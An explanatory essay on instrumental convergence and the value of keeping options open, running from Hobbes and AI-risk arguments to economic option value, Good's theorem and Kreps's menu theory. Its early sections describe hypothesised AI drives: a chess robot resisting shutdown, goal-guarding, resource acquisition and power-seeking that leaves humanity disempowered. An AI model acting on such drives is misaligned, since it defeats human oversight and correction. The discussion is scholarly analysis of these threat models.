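# Keeping Options Open: When Power, Wealth and Flexibility Serve Almost Any Goal

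## The question, and the basic arithmetic of options

Instrumental convergence is the claim that a wide range of final goals share some instrumental goals. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with a further goal. An agent is anything that chooses actions to bring something about, such as a person, a firm or a chess program. A woman who wants to paint and a man who wants to breed racehorses have different final goals, but both do better with money, good health and free time, and both have reason to hesitate before doing something they can't undo.

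The open question is how general this pattern is. Perhaps any competent decision-maker with almost any goal will gather resources and keep its options open, or perhaps this holds only under conditions that many real choices don't meet. The underlying argument takes one line, and most of the disagreement is about when it applies.

### Where the idea comes from

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave an early version of this idea in 1651. He defined a man's power as "his present means to obtain some future apparent good", whatever that good may be, and counted riches, reputation and friends among the powers that help to get more power. He then ascribed to all mankind "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power". He gave two reasons for this desire, which have little to do with greed. People want to be sure they can satisfy their future desires, as well as enjoy a thing once, and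 even a man content with moderate power can't be sure of keeping it unless he acquires more. The second reason depends on rivals, so it would lose most of its force for someone living alone on an island, but that person would still have reason to provide for future desires.

Three and a half centuries later, the computer scientist Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, made a similar argument about machines. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", by which he meant only "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Such systems would try to understand and improve themselves, protect their goals from alteration, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of his lecture on the paper, gave the example of a robot whose goal is to play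 chess. It can't play chess when it is switched off, so it would act to prevent anyone from switching it off, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. Space, time, energy and matter are useful for the same sort of reason, because an agent with more of them can do more of almost anything.

He allowed exceptions. In one, which he credited to Carl Shulman, an agent in a conflict gives itself a desire for revenge, even when revenge would harm it, and lets its opponent see the change. This makes its threat to retaliate believable, so changing its goals helps the agent achieve its original ones.

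The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis in 2012. In the wording that Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, treats as the leading statement, there are several things whose attainment would raise the chances of an agent's goal coming about, "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Bostrom concluded that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. His list has five entries:

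- self-preservation
- keeping one's final goals unchanged
- cognitive enhancement
- better technology
- resources

He paired the convergence thesis with the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, an observer can infer little about what an agent wants from how intelligent it is, and convergence is one of the few remaining ways to predict what it will do.

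Power is missing from the list. Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that neither Omohundro nor Bostrom makes much explicit use of the concept. Later writers made it central, since survival, resources, information and better thinking all let an agent do more.

### The larger-set argument

Decision theorists draw a series of choices as a decision tree. At some forks the agent chooses, at others the result is random, and every path ends in an outcome. Suppose a traveller has a meeting on Friday that has a 30 percent chance of moving to Monday. A fixed ticket for Friday costs $60 and is worthless on any other day. A flexible ticket costs $75 and is good on both days. The traveller first chooses a ticket, then learns whether the meeting has moved. If it has, a traveller with a fixed ticket has to spend another $60.

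Each plan for getting through the tree gives a probability distribution over outcomes, called a lottery. The fixed ticket is a 70 percent chance of having spent $60 and a 30 percent chance of having spent $120. Expected utility is the average of how good the outcomes are for the agent, weighted by their probabilities. If money is all that matters to this traveller, the flexible ticket is better by $3, because it costs a certain $75 while the fixed ticket costs $78 on average (60 + 0.3 × 60). Being able to choose the day later is worth $18 to the traveller and costs an extra $15. That $18 is the option value, the gain in expected utility from being able to choose later instead of now.

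Researchers dispute whether every capable agent behaves like a maximizer of expected utility. Omohundro thought that a self-improving system would eventually do so, because otherwise it would be open to waste or exploitation. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will keep driving between them and returning to where it started. Tarsney doubts this argument but still uses the assumption, because it allows agents to have any goals.

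An option is a course of action or an outcome that the agent can still choose later. Power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, whatever the agent turns out to want. According to Tarsney, position A gives more power than position B if every lottery the agent could get from B is also available from A, along with some others.

Now the argument. Let B be a set of options, and let A contain everything in B and something more. The best item in B is also in A. So the best item in A is at least as good:

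max u(A) ≥ max u(B), for every utility function u.

Here u can be any rule that assigns each option a value for the agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Harmful Options* makes the same point in everyday terms. Someone who has X and is offered a Y they know to be worse can always keep X.

Several entries on the lists above fit this pattern, at least roughly. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, over what happens without it. A living agent could get nearly the same lottery by doing nothing, and has others too. Free information also fits, because an agent that has learned something can still act as though it hadn't. The statistician I. J. Good proved in the 1960s that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximizes expected utility. Tarsney uses both examples and grants that both require some idealization.

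"At least as good" is a weak conclusion, compatible with a gain of exactly zero. To see how large the gain might be, suppose each option has a value between 0 and 1, with every value in that range equally likely and no option's value telling you anything about another's. The best of n options is below some level x only if all n are, which has probability xⁿ. Averaging over all levels gives

average of the best = ∫₀¹ (1 − xⁿ) dx = 1 − 1/(n+1) = n/(n+1).

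Dropping n points at random on a line from 0 to 1 gives the same result. The points cut the line into n+1 gaps, and by symmetry each gap has an average length of 1/(n+1). The highest point lies one gap below 1, so the best of n options averages n/(n+1). The lowest point lies one gap above 0, so the worst of m options averages 1/(m+1).

| Number of options | Average value of the best | Gain from one more option | Average value of the worst |
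|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.050 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.024 | 0.167 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.008 | 0.091 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.0001 | 0.010 |

When someone with opposed interests does the choosing, the agent gets the worst available outcome. If the opponent picks among three outcomes, the agent can expect 0.25. Cutting the opponent's choices to one raises that to 0.5, the same gain the agent would get by increasing its own choices from one to three.

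The third column matters most, though. A second option adds a sixth of the whole scale, while an eleventh adds less than a hundredth. Real options add even less because they resemble one another, as when someone who already has one brand of a tea buys a second brand of the same tea and gains almost nothing.

### What has to hold for the argument to work

The inequality above assumes that the extra options have no drawbacks. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, observes that if "power" means an ability to pursue one's ends without drawbacks, it is useful, but so are birthday candles without drawbacks, and nobody predicts an army of robots wielding them. When power means having more options, he adds, its usefulness is less certain, because more options take longer to consider, and it isn't irrational to want a curated list. The inequality also assumes that the larger set of options contains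 the smaller one, which isn't true of most real choices. As Tarsney notes, they involve trade-offs, and each action closes off something that another leaves open. Moving to the city, for example, adds a hundred possible jobs but removes the one on the family farm. An agent who wants the farm job is worse off with the larger set, and the inequality doesn't apply because that set doesn't include the farm job.

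Having the options must also not change how other people behave. Gallow notes that having more options than everyone else can breed resentment and competition. Conversely, the threat made by Shulman's vengeful agent works because the agent has given up the option of calmly letting things go.

Finally, the options must not change how the agent will choose. Someone who keeps no biscuits in the house has fewer options in the evening than a neighbour with a full tin, but may have a better evening without the temptation. The proof that more options are never worse assumes that the agent will later pick the option it now ranks highest. Tarsney explicitly makes the standard assumption that agents are certain their utilities will stay the same and that they will keep maximizing them.

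### Two kinds of ignorance

The traveller paid for flexibility because they didn't know whether the meeting would stay on Friday. If they had been certain it would, the flexible ticket would have wasted $15. An agent's own uncertainty can give it a reason to keep its options open, whether it is unsure about facts it has yet to learn or about its future tastes. A student who puts off choosing between law and medicine, for example, may have all the facts and still not know which life will suit them.

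Suppose a woman is walking toward a fork in the road, with one shop to the left and nine to the right. A neighbour who doesn't know which shop she is going to, and has no reason to think any of the ten more likely than another, should put the odds at nine to one that she turns right. In fact she is going to the shoe repairer on the right, and the other eight shops on that street could close without affecting her. She isn't trying to keep her options open, yet she walks toward the larger set of shops, as the neighbour could have predicted without knowing her errand.

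An example with uniform random values shows how the two cases differ. Ten options have independent values between 0 and 1, with nine options down one branch and one down the other. An agent who will learn the values only after taking a branch expects the best option to be worth 0.9 on the first branch and 0.5 on the second. This agent always takes the first branch and would give up as much as 0.4 to be allowed to. An agent who already knows the values takes whichever branch has the best option. That is the branch with nine options in nine cases out of ten, and in the tenth case this agent would give up some value to take the other branch.

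So a statement like "most goals favour power" can be true without describing any agent's motive. It depends on how the observer spreads probability over the possible goals, which should change as the observer learns more. If the woman has a prescription in her hand and the lone shop on the left is a chemist, the neighbour's bet was a bad one. Gallow gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to fetch you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or developing advanced technology would only delay the milk. The formal work on the thesis mostly takes the observer's point of view. Tarsney and Gallow both model ignorance of an agent's goals by drawing those goals at random, and Alexander Turner and colleagues rely on a related symmetry between possible goals in their theorems on power-seeking.

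### Three claims of rising strength

Bostrom's sentence begins with a claim about what would help an agent and ends with one about what agents will probably do. Gallow and Thorstad both object to conflating the two, and Thorstad also asks how far agents would go in pursuing what helps them.

The weakest claim is that power is useful to have for most goals, which is close to the larger-set argument put into words. A stronger claim is that power is worth pursuing once the agent has weighed the drawbacks and the risks. Gallow remarks that a billion dollars might well help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try for it because he values the time more and would probably fail. Some people have answered that the drawbacks would be small for a superintelligent agent. He replies that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the drawbacks small has already assumed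 something about the agent's desires. His reply seems right about time and effort, but less so about the chance of failure, which he lists separately and which greater ability could reduce regardless of what the agent wanted.

The strongest claim is that agents will pursue power so far that others permanently lose control. Thorstad uses human examples to show how far this goes beyond the weaker claims. He very much hopes to receive his monthly pay, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, and hardly anybody seeks permanent control over humanity. He wouldn't rob the bank because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The example applies to another agent only if that agent has similar scruples, and the arithmetic of options doesn't determine whether it does.

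Arguments for catastrophe from AI depend on this strongest claim. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) begins from the hypothesis that suitably strategic planning agents will, by default, have instrumental incentives to gain and keep power. He needs further premises to reach the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity. He first put the chance of the whole sequence happening by 2070 at about 5 percent, and a year later raised his estimate to more than 10 percent.

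The uniform example shows how the three claims differ. Suppose acquiring each additional option lowers the agent's payoff by 0.01. Another option is always useful, since the gain in the table never reaches zero. But it is worth acquiring only while the gain exceeds 0.01, so an agent that starts with one option will stop when it has nine. It would go on without limit only if acquiring more options didn't lower its payoff at all. Bostrom thought this would be almost true for a sufficiently advanced agent. His example is an agent that wants just 32 paperclips and, having made them, keeps gathering resources to recount them, because each recount makes it slightly more certain of the total and it has nothing better to do. It would stop if every recount lowered its payoff by even a small fixed amount.

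## A valley that can be dammed only once

The traveller with the flexible ticket paid $15 extra to leave the day open. A government that leaves a wild valley undammed also pays for flexibility, by giving up the income it could have had from the dam in the meantime. It can still build later, but once it has built, it can't get the wild valley back. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed how this irreversibility affects the decision, and the French economist Claude Henry published a parallel analysis the same year. According to Dasgupta (2017), in *Kenneth Arrow on Public Goods, Public Policy, and Environmental Economics*, Arrow and Fisher were inspired by John Krutilla's 1967 plea for public protection of places of natural beauty, which markets give nobody an incentive to provide.

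The planner in this problem knows her own tastes and lacks only facts about the valley. No rival can build there first.

### The arithmetic of waiting

Suppose a dam pays 7 in each of two periods. The wild valley pays 5 in the first period, perhaps from fishing and tourism. In the second period, it pays either 12 or 0 with equal chance, depending on whether anything living there turns out to be valuable. The planner wants the highest expected total and doesn't discount the future.

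Building at once gives 7 + 7 = 14. If she leaves the valley wild at first and learns nothing before the second period, she then chooses between a certain 7 from building and an average of 6 from leaving it wild. She builds, for a total of 5 + 7 = 12. But if biologists find out the valley's later value before she has to choose, she keeps it wild when it is worth 12 and builds when it is worth 0. That averages 9.5, for a total of 5 + 9.5 = 14.5. Building at once is therefore better than waiting by 2 if no research is coming, but worse by 0.5 if it is.

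The research is worth 2.5 to a planner who has left the valley alone, and nothing to one who has already built the dam, because she can't act on the findings. Economists call this 2.5 the quasi-option value. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, define it as what someone who hasn't yet developed gains from being able to learn about the benefits that development would rule out.

If the fishing and tourism pay 4 instead of 5, waiting for the research gives 13.5, while building at once still gives 14. The research is still worth 2.5, but now the planner should build at once. Someone who knew only the value of the research couldn't predict what she would do.

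Dasgupta's version of the model shows where the line falls. Let B₀ be the net benefit of developing in the first period. With probability p the planner will later wish she hadn't developed, and the net benefit of development in that case is Bₓ, a negative number. With a discount rate of r, she should develop now only if

B₀ + pBₓ/(1 + r) > 0.

If the dam could be removed later, B₀ > 0 would be enough to justify building it. In the valley, B₀ is 7 − 5 = 2, Bₓ is 7 − 12 = −5, p is one half and r is zero, so the sum is 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 and the planner should wait. If the fishing pays 4 instead of 5, the sum is 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 and she should build. She cares only about the average, so these results don't depend on a dislike of risk.

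Whether she should wait depends on how much it costs to remove the dam. If removal were free, building first would give 7 now and an average of 9.5 later, for a total of 16.5, and she would have no reason to wait. If removal cost 3, building first would still give 15, compared with 14.5 for waiting. Waiting becomes the better plan only when removal costs more than 4.

Fisher and Hanemann also assume that the planner learns just as much whether or not she develops. They think this is right for wild species, because biologists learn what a plant is good for by studying it. If developing part of the valley were the only way to find out what the rest was worth, similar reasoning could favour developing that part. Their example is a perennial relative of corn, found in the Sierra de Manantlán in Mexico, that is immune to several corn viruses. In their partly hypothetical figures, the expected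 future benefits are $3.111 billion from developing the plant's habitat and only $0.763 billion from preserving it. The option value is still $0.328 billion, so the habitat should be developed only if the immediate benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than that amount.

### Two things called option value

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) brought a different measure into wide use, and some economists took the two to be the same. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, separates them by asking what the planner could get in each of several situations. For the valley the amounts are:

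| | Wild valley pays 5 now | Wild valley pays 4 now |
|---|---|---|
| Build at once | 14 | 14 |
| Leave it wild for good | 11 | 10 |
| Wait, and decide later without learning | 12 | 11 |
| Wait, and decide later after learning | 14.5 | 13.5 |
| Net value of building at once, against never building | 3 | 4 |
| Simple option value | 1 | 1 |
| Quasi-option value | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Dixit-Pindyck option value | 0.5 | 0 |

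The simple option value is the planner's gain from being able to build later, even if she learns nothing (12 − 11). The quasi-option value is the additional gain from learning (14.5 − 12). Traeger proves that she should wait exactly when the sum of the two exceeds the net value of building at once. The sum here is 3.5, so she should wait in the left column, where that net value is 3, and build at once in the right column, where it is 4.

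The Dixit-Pindyck value is the best the planner can do when she may wait and learn, minus the best she can do when she must decide now or never. In the left column that is 14.5 − 14 = 0.5. This value already accounts for what she gives up by waiting, so she should wait whenever it is positive. The quasi-option value doesn't account for that loss, so a planner who took the 2.5 as a reason to preserve the valley would make the wrong choice in the right column.

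Dixit and Pindyck's best-known example is a factory that makes one widget a year and costs $1,600 to build. Widgets sell for $200 now. Next year the price will rise to $300 or fall to $100 with equal chance, then stay there forever. The interest rate is 10 percent. An average of $200 a year forever, starting next year, is worth $2,000 today, so building now has a net value of −1,600 + 200 + 2,000 = $600. A firm that had to decide now or never would build, but a firm that can wait will build next year only if the price has risen, and that plan is worth $773 today.

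If the price goes up, the firm that waited is about $55 worse off than if it had built at once, because it lost a year of business but partly made up for this by paying for the factory a year later. If the price goes down, it avoids a $400 loss. The two cases are equally likely, so waiting gains $173 on average, which is the Dixit-Pindyck value. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) puts the quasi-option value of the same factory at $227, which is the $773 less the $545 the firm would get by deciding now to build next year regardless of the price.

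### Free information

The research could only help the planner who waited, and this holds far beyond valleys. I. J. Good's theorem of 1967 concerns an agent who can either choose an act now or make a free observation first and choose afterwards. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof. For each act j and each possible observation k, let f(j,k) be the part of the act's expected utility that comes from the cases in which the agent would observe k. Then

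Σₖ maxⱼ f(j,k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j,k).

The left side is the expected utility of looking first, since the agent can pick the best act for each observation. On the right, the agent has to pick one act for all observations. Looking first can't do worse, since the agent can ignore the result.

In the valley's second period, building contributes 3.5 in each of the two cases, while leaving the valley wild contributes 6 in one case and 0 in the other. Looking first gives 6 + 3.5 = 9.5, which is again 2.5 more than the 7 from choosing blind.

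The gain is zero if the same act is best whatever the agent observes. The planner will build in the second period unless the chance that the valley is worth 12 exceeds 7/12, or about 58 percent. A survey that could move that chance only from 50 percent to 45 or 55 would be worth nothing to her.

Torsell finds close forerunners of Good's proof in an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and a 1954 book by the statistician Leonard Savage.

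The proof assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, revises probabilities by the standard rule and loses nothing, financially or otherwise, by making the observation. Someone halfway through a detective novel, for example, may be worse off for hearing who did it. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion "clearly false" without its presuppositions. The observation also must not change the facts the agent cares about, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent whose rivals behave differently once they know what the agent has learned.

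Under those assumptions, the theorem settles the valley problem as long as the choice is all or nothing. Better research can raise the value of waiting but can't change the value of building at once, so the prospect of it will never lead a planner to build who would otherwise have waited. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proves this for any choice that completely fixes the next one, and calls the result trivial.

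### Choices of how much

Most decisions are about amounts, such as how much of the valley to flood or how much to save. In these decisions, information usually has some value whatever the agent chooses first, and what matters is which choice makes it most valuable. Economists use the term "irreversibility effect" for the tendency of an agent who expects to learn more to choose more flexibly now. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* points out that the effect holds if the value of information rises with flexibility. This is because the payoff from any first choice is what it would bring without learning plus what learning adds.

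Epstein gave the standard test. Let x be the amount chosen now, y the later choice, and q the agent's beliefs at that later time, meaning the probability qᵢ of each possible state zᵢ of the world. The best the agent can then expect is

J(x, q) = max over y of Σᵢ qᵢ U(x, y, zᵢ).

Jₓ is the slope of J in x, which is how much a little more x now will be worth later. If Jₓ is convex in q, meaning that its graph curves upward, better information leads the agent to choose a larger x. If Jₓ is concave, better information leads to a smaller x. If it is neither, better information can lead to a larger or smaller x, depending on the kind of information and the agent's starting beliefs.

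Curvature matters because information spreads beliefs out. Before the research, the planner puts the chance of 12 at one half. Afterwards she will put it at either one or zero, which average to one half. When a graph curves upward, its average height at two points is at least its height midway between them.

Suppose she can leave any share x of the valley wild, with all payoffs in proportion. If q is now the chance of 12, her best second-period payoff is 7 + x·max(0, 12q − 7), so the slope in x is max(0, 12q − 7). The slope is convex in q because it is zero up to q = 7/12 and then rises in a straight line. If she learns nothing, q stays at one half and the slope is zero. With full information, q becomes 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the slope averages 2.5. So learning favours leaving more of the valley wild. Epstein gets the same shape for a planner deciding how much farmland to pave for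 highways. An extra acre left unpaved is worth nothing later if the planner would then pave it anyway, but worth something if she would want it as farmland.

He also found a case with the opposite result. A saver divides wealth among three periods. Money saved in the first period earns a known return, and money saved in the second earns an uncertain one. Some news about the uncertain return arrives before the second-period decision. Saving is the flexible choice because spending is irreversible. The prospect of news gives people a reason to save more, since they will be able to use the money better. But it also makes the future look better overall, which is a reason to spend more now.

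Whether the prospect of better information raises or lowers saving depends on relative risk aversion, a number that measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as a person gets richer. At 1, doubling someone's spending halves the value of another dollar to them, and at 2, it cuts that value to a quarter. Epstein shows that for savers whose relative risk aversion is constant, the prospect of better information raises first-period saving if the number is below 1, has no effect at 1, and lowers saving above 1.

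For example, suppose the first-period return is zero and second-period savings are equally likely to keep their value or lose three quarters of it. A saver with risk aversion of one half saves 61.0 percent of their wealth in the first period if they will learn nothing before the second, and 61.6 percent if they will learn the return in time. For a saver with risk aversion of 2, the share falls from 72.1 percent to 71.8 percent. The changes are small, but the second saver keeps less in reserve when they expect to learn the return.

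### How often does the effect fail?

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that economists have read too much into results like this. Epstein's condition is sufficient to establish the direction of the effect, but the effect may still hold when the condition fails. They show that two later conditions, proposed as necessary, are also only sufficient. For one of these, they take a numerical example in which the effect fails and change one of its benefit functions. The effect then holds, even though the condition still fails.

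They also dispute one of Epstein's examples. A firm buys machines, then gets news about the price of its product, and then hires workers. Depending on its technology, the prospect of more informative news may lead it to buy more machines or fewer, so the effect seems to fail. Narain and colleagues answer that it isn't obvious which choice is flexible, because the firm can't later add or remove machines. They measure flexibility by the range of output the firm can reach. Fewer machines give a wider range when workers can easily replace machines, and more machines do otherwise. In both cases, the prospect of more informative news moves the firm toward the wider range.

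That leaves two real failures on their account. One requires benefit functions of an unusual shape, and the other is the case of the saver. They trace the saver's behaviour to a strong wish to keep spending steady from one period to the next. The usual formula uses the same number for this wish and for risk aversion, so they ran simulations with a formula that separates them. Saving fell in response to learning only when the wish for steady spending was strong, whatever the risk aversion. They call this case somewhat special. It doesn't seem very special for saving, since plenty of people care about a steady income, though it may be for a company that cares only about its total profits.

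Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Option Value and Flexibility*, come to a much less friendly conclusion, and by a more general route. Epstein's test uses J, which one can find only after solving the later decision. They wanted a test on the payoffs themselves. Let a be today's choice, b tomorrow's, s the unknown state, and U(s, a, b) the payoff, with subscripts for partial derivatives. They prove that more information always pushes a the same way, for all beliefs and all kinds of information, only if there are functions d(a, b) and M(a, b) such that

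U_ab + U_bb·d = M·U_b for every state s.

The equation requires that one can relabel tomorrow's choices so that the best one depends only on what the agent then believes, not on what the agent did today. If the equation holds and b is a single number, learning raises a when M + d_b is never negative, and lowers it when M + d_b is never positive. Most payoff functions fail the equation, and then whether learning raises or lowers a depends on the details.

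An investor buys a portfolio now and can adjust it later, at a cost that depends only on the size of the adjustment. If returns are proportional to holdings, the best adjustment depends on the news and not on the first portfolio. The prospect of news therefore has no effect on the first portfolio, even though changing it is expensive. The valley was different because damming it carried no adjustment cost but could not be undone. Salanié and Treich find that when gradually rising costs replace such a hard limit, the irreversibility effect usually stops being systematic. Even for a risk-neutral owner deciding how much forest to cut, the direction of the effect then depends on the third derivatives of the cost function, which hardly anyone could know.

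Salanié and Treich also reverse the usual idea of flexibility. Where their equation holds, an agent who expects to learn more favours choices today that make tomorrow's mistakes more damaging, because being well informed gives the agent less reason to fear mistakes. They show that a firm expecting a good price forecast will buy more machines under two standard descriptions of technology. One is the Cobb-Douglas function, in which output is a product of powers of capital and labour. Narain and colleagues would call the extra machines flexible, since under Cobb-Douglas they widen the range of output. Salanié and Treich say that such choices appear less flexible, since they leave fewer of tomorrow's decisions within reach at a given cost. The two papers agree that the firm buys more machines but disagree about whether to call that choice flexible. This is a serious problem for anyone hoping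 to predict behaviour from a general taste for flexibility, because they must know the firm's technology before they can say which choice the prediction favours.

### When both choices are irreversible

Some decisions close off a valuable option whichever way they go. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) describes climate policy this way. A power company that installs equipment to cut its emissions can't get the money back if warming turns out to be harmless, which is a reason to wait. But there is also a reason to act now, because greenhouse gases stay in the air for a long time and some of the damage is permanent. Advice to keep options open therefore doesn't help with this decision unless it specifies which option to keep.

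Waiting can be only slightly better than cutting emissions at once. Suppose the cut costs 10, all for equipment with no resale value. Emissions are equally likely to be harmful or harmless, and scientists will find out which before the second period. If they are harmful, the first period's emissions do 8 of permanent damage and the second period's do 20. Never cutting does 14 of damage on average, so a government that had to decide now or never would cut at once, for 10. A government that can wait for the scientists loses 8 + 10 = 18 if emissions are harmful and nothing if they are harmless, an average of 9, so it should wait.

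If the first period's damage is 12 instead of 8, waiting costs 11 and cutting at once is again the better choice. If the damage stays at 8 but companies can resell the equipment for 4 should emissions prove harmless, cutting at once costs 8 on average, which is also better than waiting.

Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, weighs the same two opposing pressures, to emit less today and to invest less in pollution control. In an earlier model of his, which Pindyck summarizes, the pollution never goes away. If none of the policy's cost is sunk, faster learning lowers first-period emissions, as in the valley. If some of the cost is sunk, faster learning can raise or lower them. Even without sunk costs, the effect depends on the form of the damages. Salanié and Treich confirm an earlier finding that the prospect of learning raises early emissions when benefits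 and damages are both quadratic, and show that this effect can disappear or reverse with other functions.

Pindyck's own model lets the damage done by each unit of pollution drift up and down at random over time, so that the uncertainty never ends. The government can pay once to bring emissions to zero for good. With no uncertainty, it should do so as soon as the avoided damage is worth the cost. With uncertainty, it should wait until the damage per unit reaches that level multiplied by γ/(γ − 1). If damage has no trend, r is the discount rate and σ is the yearly volatility of damage,

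γ = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²).

At a discount rate of 4 percent and a volatility of 20 percent, γ and the multiplier are both 2, so the government should wait until the damage is twice as bad as an ordinary cost-benefit comparison would require. This assumes that the whole cost of the policy is sunk and that the government can't reverse the policy later.

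## Choosing a menu before knowing your own tastes

The planner in the valley knew what she wanted but lacked facts about the world. Someone who books a restaurant three months ahead may have the opposite problem, because they can read the menu today but don't know what they will feel like eating. The economist David Kreps built a theory of such choices in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979). In his model, a person first chooses a set of items, which economists call a menu, and later chooses one item from it. Kreps asked what someone's ranking of menus reveals about the tastes they expect to have.

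### Kreps's theorem

Suppose a diner is equally likely to end up in either of two moods, and the numbers measure how good each meal would be for them.

| What the restaurant serves | Light mood | Hungry mood | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish only | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Curry only | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Both | 10 | 8 | 9 |

The restaurant with both dishes beats the fish restaurant by 2 and the curry restaurant by 4. If the diner already knew they would be in the light mood, having curry on the menu would add nothing. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, point out that any diner who knows their future taste judges a menu by its best dish, so they can't strictly prefer the pair to each dish on its own. On Kreps's account, a diner who does prefer the pair to either dish must be unsure of their future taste.

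Kreps assumed three things about how a person ranks menus:

- They can compare any two menus, and their comparisons never go round in a circle.
- They never rank a menu below a smaller menu that it contains.
- If adding certain items to a menu gains them nothing, adding those items still gains nothing after the menu has grown in other ways.

The last assumption is the least obvious. Someone who would always rather have fish than soup gains nothing when a restaurant that serves only fish adds soup. Under this assumption, they also gain nothing when a restaurant that serves fish and curry adds soup. A person would violate it if they felt that two dishes gave them no real choice but three did.

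Kreps proved that, with a finite number of items, a ranking meets these conditions exactly when there are possible tastes s, and values U(b, s) for each item b under each taste, such that the ranking follows

V(x) = Σₛ max over b in x of U(b, s).

So a menu x is worth the sum of the values U of its best item under each possible taste. These values already include the probability of each taste. In the example, fish in the light mood counts as 5, which is 10 times one half, and curry in the hungry mood counts as 4, giving the 9 in the table.

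The assumptions don't mention tastes, so the proof has to construct them. One way is to take each menu that already includes every item that would add nothing to it, and invent a taste under which everything on that menu is worthless and everything off it is worth the same positive amount. With suitable weights, these tastes reproduce the whole ranking. Probably nobody has tastes like these, but the theorem requires only that the person ranks menus as if they did.

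The theorem therefore can't show that anyone should prefer larger menus, because Kreps assumed that larger menus are never worse. He proved that someone who ranks menus this way, and who also treats useless additions consistently, can be described as unsure of their future tastes. *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility* (Gorno and Natenzon, 2018) drops the condition on useless additions and keeps the one on larger menus. Each possible future taste then gives the menu a best item, and the menu is worth only as much as the least valuable of these best items. This describes someone extremely pessimistic about their future tastes, and it also fits the person who wants at least three dishes.

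### What lotteries add

Kreps's method has a weakness, which Dekel and colleagues show with a simple case. Suppose a diner ranks menus only by how many dishes they offer, and the possible dishes are fish, curry and soup. Two different sets of tastes can produce this ranking.

| | Taste 1 | Taste 2 | Taste 3 | Taste 4 | Taste 5 | Taste 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
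| Curry | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Soup | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

With tastes 1 to 3, any single dish is worth 4, any pair 5 and all three 6. With tastes 4 to 6, the values are 3, 5 and 6. Both sets of tastes rank the menus in the same order, so nobody could tell from the ranking which set the diner expects to have. Yet under tastes 1 to 3 the diner always has one favourite and is indifferent between the other two dishes, while under tastes 4 to 6 they are never indifferent between any two.

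Dekel and colleagues solve this by putting lotteries on the menu. For example, a menu might offer fish or a coin toss between curry and soup, and the restaurant might then add a coin toss between fish and curry. With tastes 1 to 3, the menu is worth 5 with or without the addition. With tastes 4 to 6, the addition raises its value from 4.5 to 5, because under taste 5 the new coin toss is worth 1.5 and each of the other options is worth only 1. A diner who would pay to add that coin toss therefore can't have tastes 1 to 3.

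They prove that this works in general. If each possible future taste ranks lotteries by expected utility, the set of tastes is essentially unique. Such a set exists whenever a person's ranking of menus is continuous, they aren't indifferent between all menus, and they don't care whether they may also toss a coin between items already on the menu. This makes it possible to compare people, since someone who is more uncertain, by the paper's definition, must have a larger set of possible tastes.

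But the result doesn't let us work out how likely the diner thinks each mood is. If the hungry mood became half as likely and every meal mattered twice as much in that mood, the diner would rank menus as before. An observer who watched them choose restaurants could learn which moods they allow for, but couldn't tell whether they expect to be hungry or just care a lot about dinner when they are.

Dekel and colleagues were mainly interested in reading the model as an account of unforeseen contingencies, as Kreps had proposed in 1992. Someone may know that things could happen that they can't list or even imagine. A woman buying a house can't name every event that might make her want a spare room, but she may have a view on how much she would want one if something came up, and she can plan around that. In the model, possible levels of satisfaction replace the missing list of events. If she has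 already considered every way she might feel, though, it's unclear whether anything is really unforeseen. Dekel and colleagues take no position on this. The model may describe how she thinks, or it may only match her choices.

### When a smaller menu is better

Dekel and colleagues also drop the assumption that larger menus are never worse. In their version, some tastes can count negatively, meaning the diner would rather not be able to satisfy them. They say people may want fewer options to avoid temptation, to avoid the difficulty of analysing a large set, or to gain an advantage over other people.

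Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, work out the case of temptation. In the morning a woman wants a vegetarian lunch, but she knows that she will crave a hamburger by lunchtime. Let u be how good each meal is when it is the only one available, and v how tempting it is. A menu A is worth

U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y).

At lunch she chooses the meal with the highest u + v. Exercising self-control lowers her utility by the difference in temptation between the most tempting meal on the menu and the one she chooses.

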